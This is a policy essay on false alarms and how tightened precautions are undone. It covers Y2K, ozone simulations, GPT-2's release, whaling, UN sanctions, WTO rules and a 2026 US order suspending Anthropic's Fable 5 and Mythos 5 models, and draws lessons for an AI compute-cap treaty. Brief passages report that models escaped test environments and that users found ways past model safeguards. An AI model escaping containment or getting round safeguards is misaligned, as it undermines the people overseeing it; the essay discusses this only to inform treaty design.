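Countries prepared for the year 2000 computer problem to different degrees. The United States, Britain and Australia made large, systematic efforts, while Italy's official body first met in February 1999 and worked only on critical systems. In November 1999 a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but none of those countries had significant failures. Many small businesses and schools had done nothing to prepare, and they too had few problems when they reopened in January.

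The third comparison is between the forecasts and what happened in the year before the deadline. The Gartner Group, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000. No critical system was known to have failed that year, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. If seven critical systems were going to fail, each with a 35% chance of failing in 1999, the chance that none would fail that year was 0.65⁷, or about 5%. By December 1999, Gartner's estimate was therefore hard to reconcile with more than a handful of critical failures still to come.

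In response, the US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion wrote that firms seldom report problems they fix quickly, and that over 70% of companies in earlier surveys had already had Year 2000 glitches. It also suggested that countries with small programmes relied less on computers. Others argued that these countries had borrowed American solutions. Quiggin replies that Italy used computers widely, and that if small firms could repair faults as they appeared, so could most large ones. He adds that if borrowing worked, Australia could have borrowed solutions too.

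The argument about borrowing is stronger than Quiggin allows. An Italian company that installed an updated American program was protected without a repair programme of its own. In the terms of Bayes' rule, its e was well above zero, so its quiet January is weaker evidence than it seems. Italy also repaired some critical systems. The comparison is therefore good evidence that countries could have left ordinary systems until they failed, but weak evidence that they could have done nothing. Quiggin himself recommended thorough work on critical systems and repairs after failure for the rest.

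Some Australian officials had reached a similar view in time. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, and was puzzled that others rated Germany and Japan as high risks. The article also reports that advocates of the spending treat the lack of disruption as evidence that it paid off. Keith Rankin defended the spending on different grounds in *Rankin On Thursday* (2000), a New Zealand column published within a week of the date change, arguing that the benefits had exceeded the costs.

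Hardly anybody has properly studied whether the Y2K alarm was false. The Australian government's report on its Y2K programme, which officials estimated at A$12 billion, was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis. Quiggin, writing 25 years later in *Y2K*, says that almost nobody has changed their mind and that serious peer-reviewed research is almost entirely lacking. The people who could have paid for an evaluation had approved the spending, so they had little to gain from one. An AI treaty could require an evaluation every time its rules are tightened, and set aside the money before anyone knows whether the result will embarrass them.

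### Worlds without the Montreal Protocol

Even when everyone takes a precaution, researchers can simulate a world in which nobody did. The best-known simulations concern the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its adjustment procedure lets the parties tighten its limits. Ozone depletion is also on Hansen and Tickner's list because a 1994 book called it a false alarm, but they classed it as a real risk.

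In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year without regulation. Their model links the atmosphere's chemistry, radiation and circulation. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing within five years. By 2060, ultraviolet radiation strong enough to burn skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

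Young and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, included the damage that extra ultraviolet radiation would have done to plants without the treaty. By the end of the century, plants and soils would have held 325–690 billion tonnes less carbon, which would have put another 115–235 parts per million of carbon dioxide into the air and warmed the planet by a further 0.5–1.0°C. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and they would have added 1.7°C by themselves, for a total of about 2.5°C, according to Eos, a science magazine.

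These simulations are much better than the rival guesses about the Year 2000 problem, because chemists had measured the mechanism. Laboratory work showed how CFCs break down ozone, and the simulated tropical collapse comes from processes that scientists already observe in the Antarctic ozone hole. The simulations still depend on an assumption about how fast people would have increased CFC production. The UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change* confirms that the 2021 study also assumed growth of 3% a year. At that rate, production in 2065 would be about ten times its 1987 level, but at 1% a year it would only be about twice that level. Governments and companies would probably also have reacted as sunburn and crop losses grew worse. The simulations estimate the harm from never acting, which is greater than the harm from acting ten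 years later would have been.

The 2009 model also left out the effect of the extra CFCs on sea surface temperatures and the chemical effects of more ultraviolet light in the lower atmosphere, according to *It's official*, a geoscience blog post on All-geo. Its author still thought the world had acted just in time.

An AI expert body could run similar simulations, but on much weaker foundations. Researchers can estimate how much compute a company would have used and roughly how well its model would have scored on tests. Nobody has a tested theory for predicting from those scores how much harm people or the model itself would then have done, so two experts could assume different figures for that step, and one could predict a catastrophe while the other predicted no harm.

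### Credit and blame

Members who can't prove that they averted a danger will probably get little credit for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election returns with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, and they conclude that this voting pattern leads governments to spend too little on prevention.

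Election returns can't show why voters behave this way. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later survey in which people in areas prone to fires or hurricanes were no more willing to pay for preparation than others, though they should have been if people undervalued preparation because they had never seen a disaster. The researchers blamed poor information and misconceptions about preparedness spending. This qualifies Healy and Malhotra's explanation more than it contradicts their result. If voters were merely short-sighted, explaining a tightening wouldn't help, but if they lacked information, an expert body might win some support by publishing what the tightening was meant to prevent. The survey measured opinions, though, and voters may not act on them.

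Governments overspent on preventing the Year 2000 problem, which does not fit the idea that they neglect prevention. Quiggin attributes the overspending to lopsided blame. A manager who left the software alone would save some money if all went well but face lawsuits if anything failed, while one who replaced everything risked nothing, because a quiet New Year could always be credited to the work. Hansen and Tickner describe the opposite pressure on health regulators. An agency that admits a hazard has to act on it, and the affected industry may then accuse it of hysteria. Mazur likewise lists regulators' loss of credibility among the harms of acting on a false warning.

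These cases probably differ in who pays. Companies that repaired their software spent their own money to protect themselves. A regulator that restricts a product imposes the cost on a firm that will fight back, for the sake of people who may never know they benefited. A compute cap is like the second case, so an expert body would mostly face pressure against tightening it.

Quiggin recommends an official sceptic, like the "devil's advocate" who once had to argue against candidates for sainthood. This would suit an expert body under pressure to tighten the treaty, but one under pressure to do nothing would need someone to argue for the alarm.

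### GPT-2

An early example from AI is GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The company published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. OpenAI said that by then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had accused the company of hype from the start.

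The lack of reported misuse of GPT-2 has several possible causes. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, since its text wandered off the subject and human propagandists were cheap. The nine months before its full release may have given researchers time to build software that detects machine-written text. People may also have misused the model without anybody noticing, because a fake review written by a model looks much like one written by a person.

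As with swine flu, the best evidence comes from a period when the precaution was incomplete. On 22 August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone could therefore download a very similar model during the last ten weeks of OpenAI's restriction, and no wave of misuse became known. This suggests that withholding the model achieved little in those weeks. The evidence is weaker for the spring, when no copy was available, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

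OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 model also tested whether the alarm had been false. Once the limit was gone, it could no longer be preventing harm, so a continued lack of visible harm pointed to a false alarm. Treaty parties can get the same kind of evidence from a provisional tightening that lapses, but not from a permanent one. They should only run this test on dangers they could survive, because nobody could have recalled GPT-2 if the release had gone badly.

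A warning can also be early rather than false. The fears of 2019 were mistaken about GPT-2 but roughly right about its successors. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert propaganda groups were using its later, much stronger models. If reviewers considered only whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous, they would count the warning as a false alarm, and governments might then wrongly discount the next warning about the same danger.

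### Three methods for an AI trigger

An expert body can't avoid the prevention paradox afterward, but its members can prepare for it on the day they tighten a limit.

Members could start by publishing predictions. These have to concern something the tightening will not prevent, or they will suffer from the same paradox. In the example of the leaked test answers, members could state an 80% chance that the existing model would do as well on questions it had never seen. If it then failed, everyone would know within weeks that the alarm was probably false. Gartner's 35% estimate was useful because people could check the forecast as 1999 went on, before the deadline. Critics should publish predictions too. Quiggin's argument carries more weight because he published his doubts in September 1999, before he could know the outcome.

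Forecasters commonly grade such predictions by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Three alarms in ten years would be too few to give a body a meaningful record. If its members attached ten smaller predictions to each alarm, governments would have thirty results to judge them by.

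Comparison with places that did not act has settled more disputes than any other method, but it is the hardest to arrange for an AI treaty. If the United States and China both joined, few developers elsewhere would have the computing power to train a comparable model. Those who could might still benefit from the treaty, as Italy may have benefited from American software repairs, or might be unable to buy enough chips. If the danger is an uncontrollable system, a disaster in one state outside the treaty would affect everyone. The method suits dangers with local effects, such as fraud or attacks on one country's hospitals. For these, the parties could let a stricter limit take effect in some states a few months before others.

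The remaining option is to test the restricted capability itself. Inspectors could let a developer train one model above the new cap, in a sealed facility, and try to make it do what the members feared. Success would show that the danger was real, but failure would be harder to interpret. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1%, but after only 6 failures it could still be as high as 39%. In 1976 British researchers injected six volunteers with swine flu, and four of them had minor symptoms. The scientists behind the American programme knew of the result, but they had some reason not to rely on it because there were only six volunteers.

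Tests of an AI model are rarely independent, because testers tend to try similar things. In Finke's example, members of the public soon defeated safeguards that had held against paid testers. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, as with saccharin, which causes cancer in rats but not in people. Similarly, a model that does something dangerous in a test facility, where it has every tool it needs, might not manage it outside.

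A sealed facility may also fail to hold the model, since models escaped from test environments this year. The members would have to weigh that risk against the value of what they would learn from the runs. Negotiators would need to exempt these runs from the cap in the treaty itself and agree on who may observe them, because a government whose companies have had to stop is unlikely to trust results from a facility its own inspectors can't enter.

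## Treaty records: how tightened rules were undone

If a test showed that an expert body had raised a false alarm, the parties to an AI treaty would still have to remove the stricter limit. Governments in four other international regimes have faced this problem. The table shows what they needed to tighten a rule, what they needed to relax it, and the default rule, which applied if they reached no decision.

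| Regime | To tighten | To relax | If there is no decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling moratorium | Three-quarters of votes cast | The same | The ban stays, except for states that objected | In force for 40 years; Japan left |
| UN sanctions with no end date | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | The same | Sanctions stay | Iraq was under embargo for almost 13 years |
| UN sanctions with an end date | The same | No vote needed | Sanctions lapse | Some lapsed as planned; Russia ended others by veto |
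| Iran "snapback" | One party's complaint | Nine votes and no veto, within 30 days | Sanctions return | Returned in September 2025, but Russia and China reject them |
| Provisional food and plant rules in world trade law | One government alone | That government, or a ruling against it | The measure stays until someone challenges it | Japan lost a case in 1999 |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Two-thirds, if consensus fails | The same, or an exemption | The schedule stays and exemptions run out | Parties brought bans forward and granted temporary exemptions |

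### The whaling moratorium

The Schedule to the 1946 whaling convention lists catch limits, seasons and protected species. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which each member government has one vote, can change it with three-quarters of the votes cast. Under the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (2019), changes must be based on scientific findings. A government that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change.

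In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The clause, printed in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule*, also committed the IWC to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider other limits. The IWC did not have to adopt any, and without a decision the limits would stay at zero. With 32 votes cast, the moratorium's supporters needed 24 to adopt it, but they would need only 9 to keep it at a vote of the same size.

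The IWC acted partly because its existing method for setting catch limits had failed. Its *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) calls that method deficient in several important respects. An undated IWC page, *The 'moratorium'*, says members also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all, a disagreement that better science could not settle.

The IWC's expert body, the Scientific Committee, spent about eight years developing a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure. It calculates a catch limit for each whale stock, allowing for uncertain counts, false catch reports and environmental disasters. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, cites a leading member of the committee who thought almost all the world's fisheries would have to close if governments applied the same procedure to them. Some minke whale stocks were still large enough for the procedure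 to allow catches.

The committee unanimously recommended the finished procedure in 1993, and the IWC praised it but did not adopt it. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the committee, resigned, writing that the IWC's reasons had "nothing to do with science". The IWC accepted the procedure the next year but would not use it until members had also agreed on an inspection scheme.

Members had been discussing that condition since 1992. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that 16 of the 28 countries at that year's meeting voted for a monitoring scheme, 11 abstained, and only Norway opposed it. The Independent noted at the time that members had plenty of room to prolong the moratorium while they debated the rest of the package. They then argued about observers on ships, satellite tracking, DNA records of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2006 their working group confirmed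 that the talks were at an impasse.

### Precaution or trap

Supporters of the moratorium can say that it was a justified precaution and still serves a purpose. The old catch limits depended on reports from whaling fleets, some of which were false. Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales after the Second World War and left about 179,000 of them, a third, out of their reports to the IWC. Other governments learned the scale of this only in the 1990s. The false reporting is a good reason to insist on inspection before anyone resumes hunting, however careful the formula for catch limits.

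Holt argues in *Dealing in Whales* that the moratorium set two conditions for reopening whaling, the recovery of stocks and a new, precautionary way of managing them. He argues that governments had only partly met these conditions. Some stocks were growing, but there was not yet clear evidence that fin whale stocks were growing. The fin whale was historically the industry's most important baleen whale by weight.

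Opponents saw the moratorium as a temporary measure that nobody could end. Morishita, a Japanese fisheries official who later chaired the IWC, quotes delegates who voted for it. Spain's delegate called it a temporary interruption, and a year earlier Britain's delegate had said Britain had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Morishita also accuses anti-whaling governments of proposing a new condition each time whaling governments accepted the last one. He was a party to the dispute, but Hammond, who was not a whaling advocate, gave a similar account of events in 1993. In 1994 the IWC closed the Southern Ocean to commercial whaling regardless of how many whales lived there, which is hard to explain as a response to uncertainty about whale numbers.

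Both readings can be right, for different years and different whale stocks. In 1982 nobody had a reliable way to set safe catch limits, and a pause was reasonable. By the mid-1990s the IWC's Scientific Committee had one, and for some minke stocks it gave a limit above zero. After that, the moratorium on those stocks rested on distrust of the whalers and on moral objections to killing whales. Either may be a good reason, but the committee could not resolve them with more research.

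A simple-majority rule would probably not have ended the deadlock, though the three-quarters rule gets much of the blame. In 2005, Japan's proposal to lift the moratorium lost by 23 votes to 29, with 5 abstentions. Japan's 2018 proposal to create a committee to set catch limits for healthy stocks and to change to simple-majority voting lost by 27 to 41, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018). The whaling side won one important vote, in 2006, when a non-binding declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed by a single vote.

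Members came closest to a compromise in 2010. The IWC's chair and vice-chair proposed to leave the moratorium's text unchanged for ten years while members accepted a smaller, supervised hunt. Japan had agreed to cut its Antarctic quota from 935 whales to 200 over the decade, but it would not accept a date for ending the Antarctic hunt. Morishita thinks many anti-whaling governments preferred no deal because opposing whaling did them no political harm at home, whereas a compromise would have looked like surrender.

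Governments that wanted to hunt whales found other ways to do so. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, so the moratorium did not bind them. Japan later withdrew its objection and hunted under scientific research permits. Iceland left the IWC in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with an objection, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 26 December 2018. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) cited the review that was due "by 1990 at the latest" and complained that the IWC had never properly considered changing the moratorium. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic and began commercial whaling in its own waters. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs* lists catch limits calculated in line with the IWC's procedure, which the IWC itself never put into practice.

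The IWC met again in Hobart, Australia, in September and October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, but it was withdrawn on the last day, as Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of three-quarters, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. The three-quarters rule therefore stops members from tightening limits as well as relaxing them, so they keep the limits they had when they stopped agreeing.

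Iceland shows that a government may give up whaling for its own reasons. It cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because of weak demand, and resumed them in June 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). Its government has since promised a bill that could permanently end commercial whaling there.

### Sanctions on Iraq

The UN Security Council needs votes from nine of its 15 members to impose sanctions, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto them. Unless the resolution sets an end date, the Council needs the same vote to lift them, so any permanent member can keep them in place alone. The lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993.

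Iraq was the main example. The Council banned almost all trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After the war, in April 1991, the Council promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once it agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It reviewed part of the embargo every 60 days until 1998. But any permanent member could block a change, and in 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had complied on weapons.

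The Council lifted the embargo in May 2003, after American and British forces overthrew the Iraqi government. American-led inspectors concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. For most of its nearly 13 years, then, the embargo targeted stockpiles that no longer existed.

The inspectors also concluded that Saddam Hussein had intended to rebuild his weapons once the sanctions ended, so the embargo may have prevented a real danger. In this case the prevention paradox favoured keeping the sanctions, because Iraq could not prove while under them that it would behave well without them.

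Ordinary Iraqis suffered most of the harm from the sanctions. From December 1996 the Council let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, which reduced the harm without lifting the embargo. The number of deaths caused by the sanctions is still disputed, partly because Iraq's government appears to have manipulated a survey of child deaths.

### Sanctions that end by themselves

In May 2000 the Council put a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. The two countries signed a peace agreement that December, and the embargo lapsed the following May. In July 2000 the Council banned trade in rough diamonds from Sierra Leone for 18 months, renewed the ban twice, and let it lapse in 2003 once the government had better control of the trade. After that, new sanctions usually had end dates. France and other members had wanted them largely because of what had happened over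 Iraq.

When sanctions have an end date, a permanent member that opposes them can end them by vetoing their renewal. Russia did this in August 2023 to sanctions on people who threatened the peace in Mali, whose military government was working with the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Thirteen of the 15 members voted for renewal. UN experts had reported on abuses by Malian forces and their foreign partners, so Russia had an interest in ending the experts' work as well as the sanctions.

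Both default rules applied to the sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions have no end date, but the mandate of the experts who monitored them and reported violations had to be renewed every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the experts stopped work a month later, while the sanctions stayed in force. An AI treaty with a permanent compute threshold and a monitoring budget that parties vote on each year could likewise keep its threshold but lose its monitoring.

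### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed with the Security Council's five permanent members and Germany to limit its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The Council's resolution therefore let any party to the deal notify it of a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

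The United States tried to use this mechanism in August 2020, two years after it had left the agreement. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members said it had no right to because it was no longer a party, and the attempt had no effect. The drafters had made the mechanism easy to trigger but had not settled whether a country that left the agreement could still use it.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. Iran had built up more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. Under the snapback rule, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. On 19 September only four members voted to keep them lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, so the resolution failed without a veto.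 If the three governments had needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed it.

The sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China called the step void, and on 18 October, when the 2015 resolution was due to expire, they declared that it had ended. Even when a default rule settles what the law requires, the states that have to carry it out may still reject it.

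The power to restore sanctions would have expired on the same day in October. The three European governments had offered to extend it by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks. When that failed, they had to either restore sanctions or let the power expire. An expiry date on a trigger can add false alarms, because governments may act on evidence they would otherwise have watched for longer.

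### Provisional measures in world trade law

The World Trade Organization's SPS ("sanitary and phytosanitary") Agreement covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from disease, pests and contaminated food. Such rules must normally rest on scientific evidence, because a government can easily use a health scare to shut out foreign farmers. As an exception, Article 5.7 lets a government adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The government must then look for the missing information and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

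Japan tested this exception in a dispute with the United States. It wanted to keep out the codling moth, whose larvae eat fruit, and accepted fruit that exporters had treated with a pesticide gas. But from 1987 it made them prove separately for every new variety of apple, cherry, nectarine or walnut that the treatment worked. The United States complained to the WTO in 1997 that variety made no difference to how well the treatment worked. Japan replied that its rule was at least a valid provisional measure.

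The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Japan in February 1999 and set out four tests, all of which a government must pass:

1. The scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The measure is based on the information available.
3. The government is trying to get the information needed for a better assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

Japan failed the last two. It had not studied whether differences between varieties affected the treatment, and the judges agreed that this information would have been relatively easy to collect. The duty to review had existed only since the agreement took effect in January 1995, but the judges held that four years was too long. They set no general deadline, because a reasonable time depends on how hard the evidence is to get. Japan dropped the requirement at the end of 1999.

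In a later case, over a disease of apple trees, the Appellate Body ruled that a government can use Article 5.7 only when there is too little evidence to assess the risk adequately, not merely because scientists are uncertain. A new AI model would often meet that test at first, but a compute threshold might not after ten years in force and hundreds of studies on the models below it.

The parties to an AI treaty could copy the third test, since MIRI's thirty-day rule does not require anyone to use that month to find out whether the alarm was true. For example, a tightened rule could lapse early if the expert body had not started the tests needed to settle the question.

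The SPS rule works only if someone can judge whether a government has done the work the rule requires. WTO members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so the losing side cannot block it alone. But the losing side can appeal, and the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. The body now has no members, so a government that loses can prevent the ruling from being adopted by appealing. The agreement's text is unchanged, but in many disputes a government can keep a provisional measure for as long as it likes.

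### Adjustments and exemptions under the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. Based on their reports, the parties can "adjust" the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they fail to reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

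An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party six months after formal notification, without ratification, and a party can opt out only by leaving the treaty. In 1987 the parties promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996, with more time for developing countries. They have reached their adjustments by consensus, so the voting rule has probably mattered mostly as a threat to parties that might hold out.

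Controlling a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment that governments must ratify. In an AI treaty, the parties could lower an existing compute threshold by adjustment, but a limit on something the negotiators had not thought of would bind only the governments that consented to it.

When a ban has proved too strict, the parties have seldom needed to raise the limit for everyone, because they can grant exemptions instead. A 1992 decision lets them exempt an "essential use" of a banned chemical, meaning one that is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and that has no feasible substitute. Under this exemption, makers of asthma inhalers kept using CFCs for years after the ban, until they had replaced the chemicals.

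The largest exemptions were for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Wealthier countries had to stop using it in 2005, but a government could apply for a "critical use" exemption if its growers had no workable alternative. An expert committee checked each application and the parties decided. For 2005 the United States received exemptions for about 9,500 tonnes, more than a third of its 1991 consumption, after a dispute that took a special meeting of the parties to resolve. By 2016 its exemption was about 235 tonnes. In an emergency, a party can also use up to 20 tonnes without permission if it notifies the treaty's secretariat.

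The applicant has to prove the need, and most exemptions end unless the parties approve them again. This limits the harm to the people worst affected by a mistaken or overly strict rule, while everyone else stays bound by it. It also gives growers a reason to look for substitutes.

The whaling convention has had both good and bad exemptions. Indigenous communities in Alaska, Greenland, Russia and the Caribbean hunt under quotas that the IWC approves, and in 2018 members voted 58 to 7 to let those quotas renew automatically under certain conditions. The convention also lets each government issue its own permits to kill whales for research, and an exemption that a government grants itself can easily become a way around the rule. Japan used these permits to take hundreds of whales a year in the Antarctic. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's research aims did not justify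 the numbers and ordered a halt, but in 2015 Japan announced a new Antarctic research programme and kept hunting there until it left the IWC.

The Montreal system of exemptions would be harder to copy for AI. Damage to the ozone layer grows with each tonne released, so exempting a few hundred tonnes of methyl bromide adds harm only in proportion. With AI, the danger may come from a single training run, which could be an exempt one. An expert body would have to judge each application by what the finished model might do, which it could not predict when it set the general limit. Exempt runs would probably need closer supervision than runs below the threshold.

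### What the default does to each mistake

A mistaken tightening does more harm the longer it lasts, so the default rule changes the action threshold. In the earlier invented example, a year of tightening caused a loss of 1 and averted half of a loss of 100, which gave a threshold of 2%. If the members knew the limit would last as long as the embargo on Iraq, it would cause a loss of almost 13, and the threshold would be about 26%. If it lasted as long as the whaling moratorium has, the threshold would be 80%. This assumes the danger would strike only once and that later losses count as much as early ones.

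A limit that nobody can lift therefore also causes missed triggers, because cautious members, or the governments that must approve their findings, will wait until they are nearly certain before adopting it. The Security Council's move to end dates suggests that governments learn to be wary of such limits. After the Iraq sanctions, several governments wanted to know when new sanctions would end before they voted for them.

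If a tightening lapses by default, a false alarm does little harm, but the parties have to keep renewing a justified limit. With a 90% chance of renewal each year, the limit would have a 59% chance of still being in force after five renewals. Russia's position on Mali suggests that the chance would be lower if one government had both a veto and a company waiting to train a large model.

The right to object, as in the whaling convention, lets the states that suffer most from a false alarm escape it without leaving the treaty. It suits dangers that shrink in proportion to the number of states taking part. Norway's whaling, for example, does not undo the protection other states give whales elsewhere. With AI, the state most likely to object to a lower cap is one whose companies train the largest models, and its objection could remove most of the safety the cap was meant to provide. No state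 can object under the Montreal rule, but the procedure is slow. Governments must submit a proposal six months before a meeting, and the adjustment takes effect about six months after it. Because the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year, the old compute threshold would by then let through models three times as capable by that measure.

A snapback makes it easier to relax a limit. The opponents of whaling had reason to fear that if they lifted the moratorium and the catches proved too high, they would never find the three-quarters of the votes needed to restore it. If any group of them could have brought back the zero limit within 30 days, a trial hunt would have been less risky, and perhaps more of them would have accepted one. Similarly, the parties to an AI treaty could agree to raise a cap after an apparent false alarm if each of them could restore it alone.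 But whales recover if hunting stops, whereas a restored cap would apply only to future training runs, and any model released in the meantime would still be in use.

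## AI alarms raised, missed and withdrawn, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the US government and the leading AI companies made decisions much like those an expert body would face. They restricted models they suspected were dangerous, and they learned of at least one danger late. Some of these cases look like false alarms or missed triggers, and for others there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

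### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of trusted organisations, so that they could find weaknesses in important software before attackers did.

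Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models and left its other models running. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, Washington time. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, ran a script that tried Fable 5 about once a minute. He lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived.

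Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the United States had applied export controls to chips before, but never to an AI model. The government's stated reason was that someone had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified that source as Amazon, an Anthropic partner. The department has not published the order, and Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop* that its legal basis is unknown. Officials may have had other worries too. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source claim that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

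Anthropic complied but objected that the reported method was narrow and that other companies' models could already do what it had made Fable 5 do. Before the release, testers from the American and British governments and from private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic had also said at the launch that no safeguards are perfect. It argued that if one narrow gap justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. The company supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

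The dispute was largely about the action threshold. Every model has gaps of this kind, so a rule that any gap justifies withdrawal sets the threshold close to zero. Anthropic wanted proof that the gap let users do something harmful they couldn't otherwise do.

### How the order ended

The department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

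In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government will test the company's most advanced models and their safeguards before a broad release. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases.

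The order took effect at once, as an emergency tightening would under MIRI's drafts, but it lacked the thirty-day limit and confirming vote that the drafts include. It lasted less than thirty days only because the two sides made a deal. A company with less to offer the government might have waited much longer. Some of the new obligations outlasted the danger that prompted them, since they apply to models that Anthropic has not built yet.

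Perez highlights how access was restored in stages as evidence came in. Laws rarely provide for this. He surveyed 40 rules and guidelines on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found only seven with binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully explained when a stopped system may run again. The American executive order on AI from early June 2026 did not authorise the government to require approval before a release. According to Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the episode, more improvised uses of export controls can be expected until Congress passes a law.

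### Whether it was a false alarm

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, an American policy institute, calls the order a false alarm and expects more. He argues that officials acted on a hypothetical risk, that several other countries already have comparable hacking abilities, and that the government should have released some evidence if it had any.

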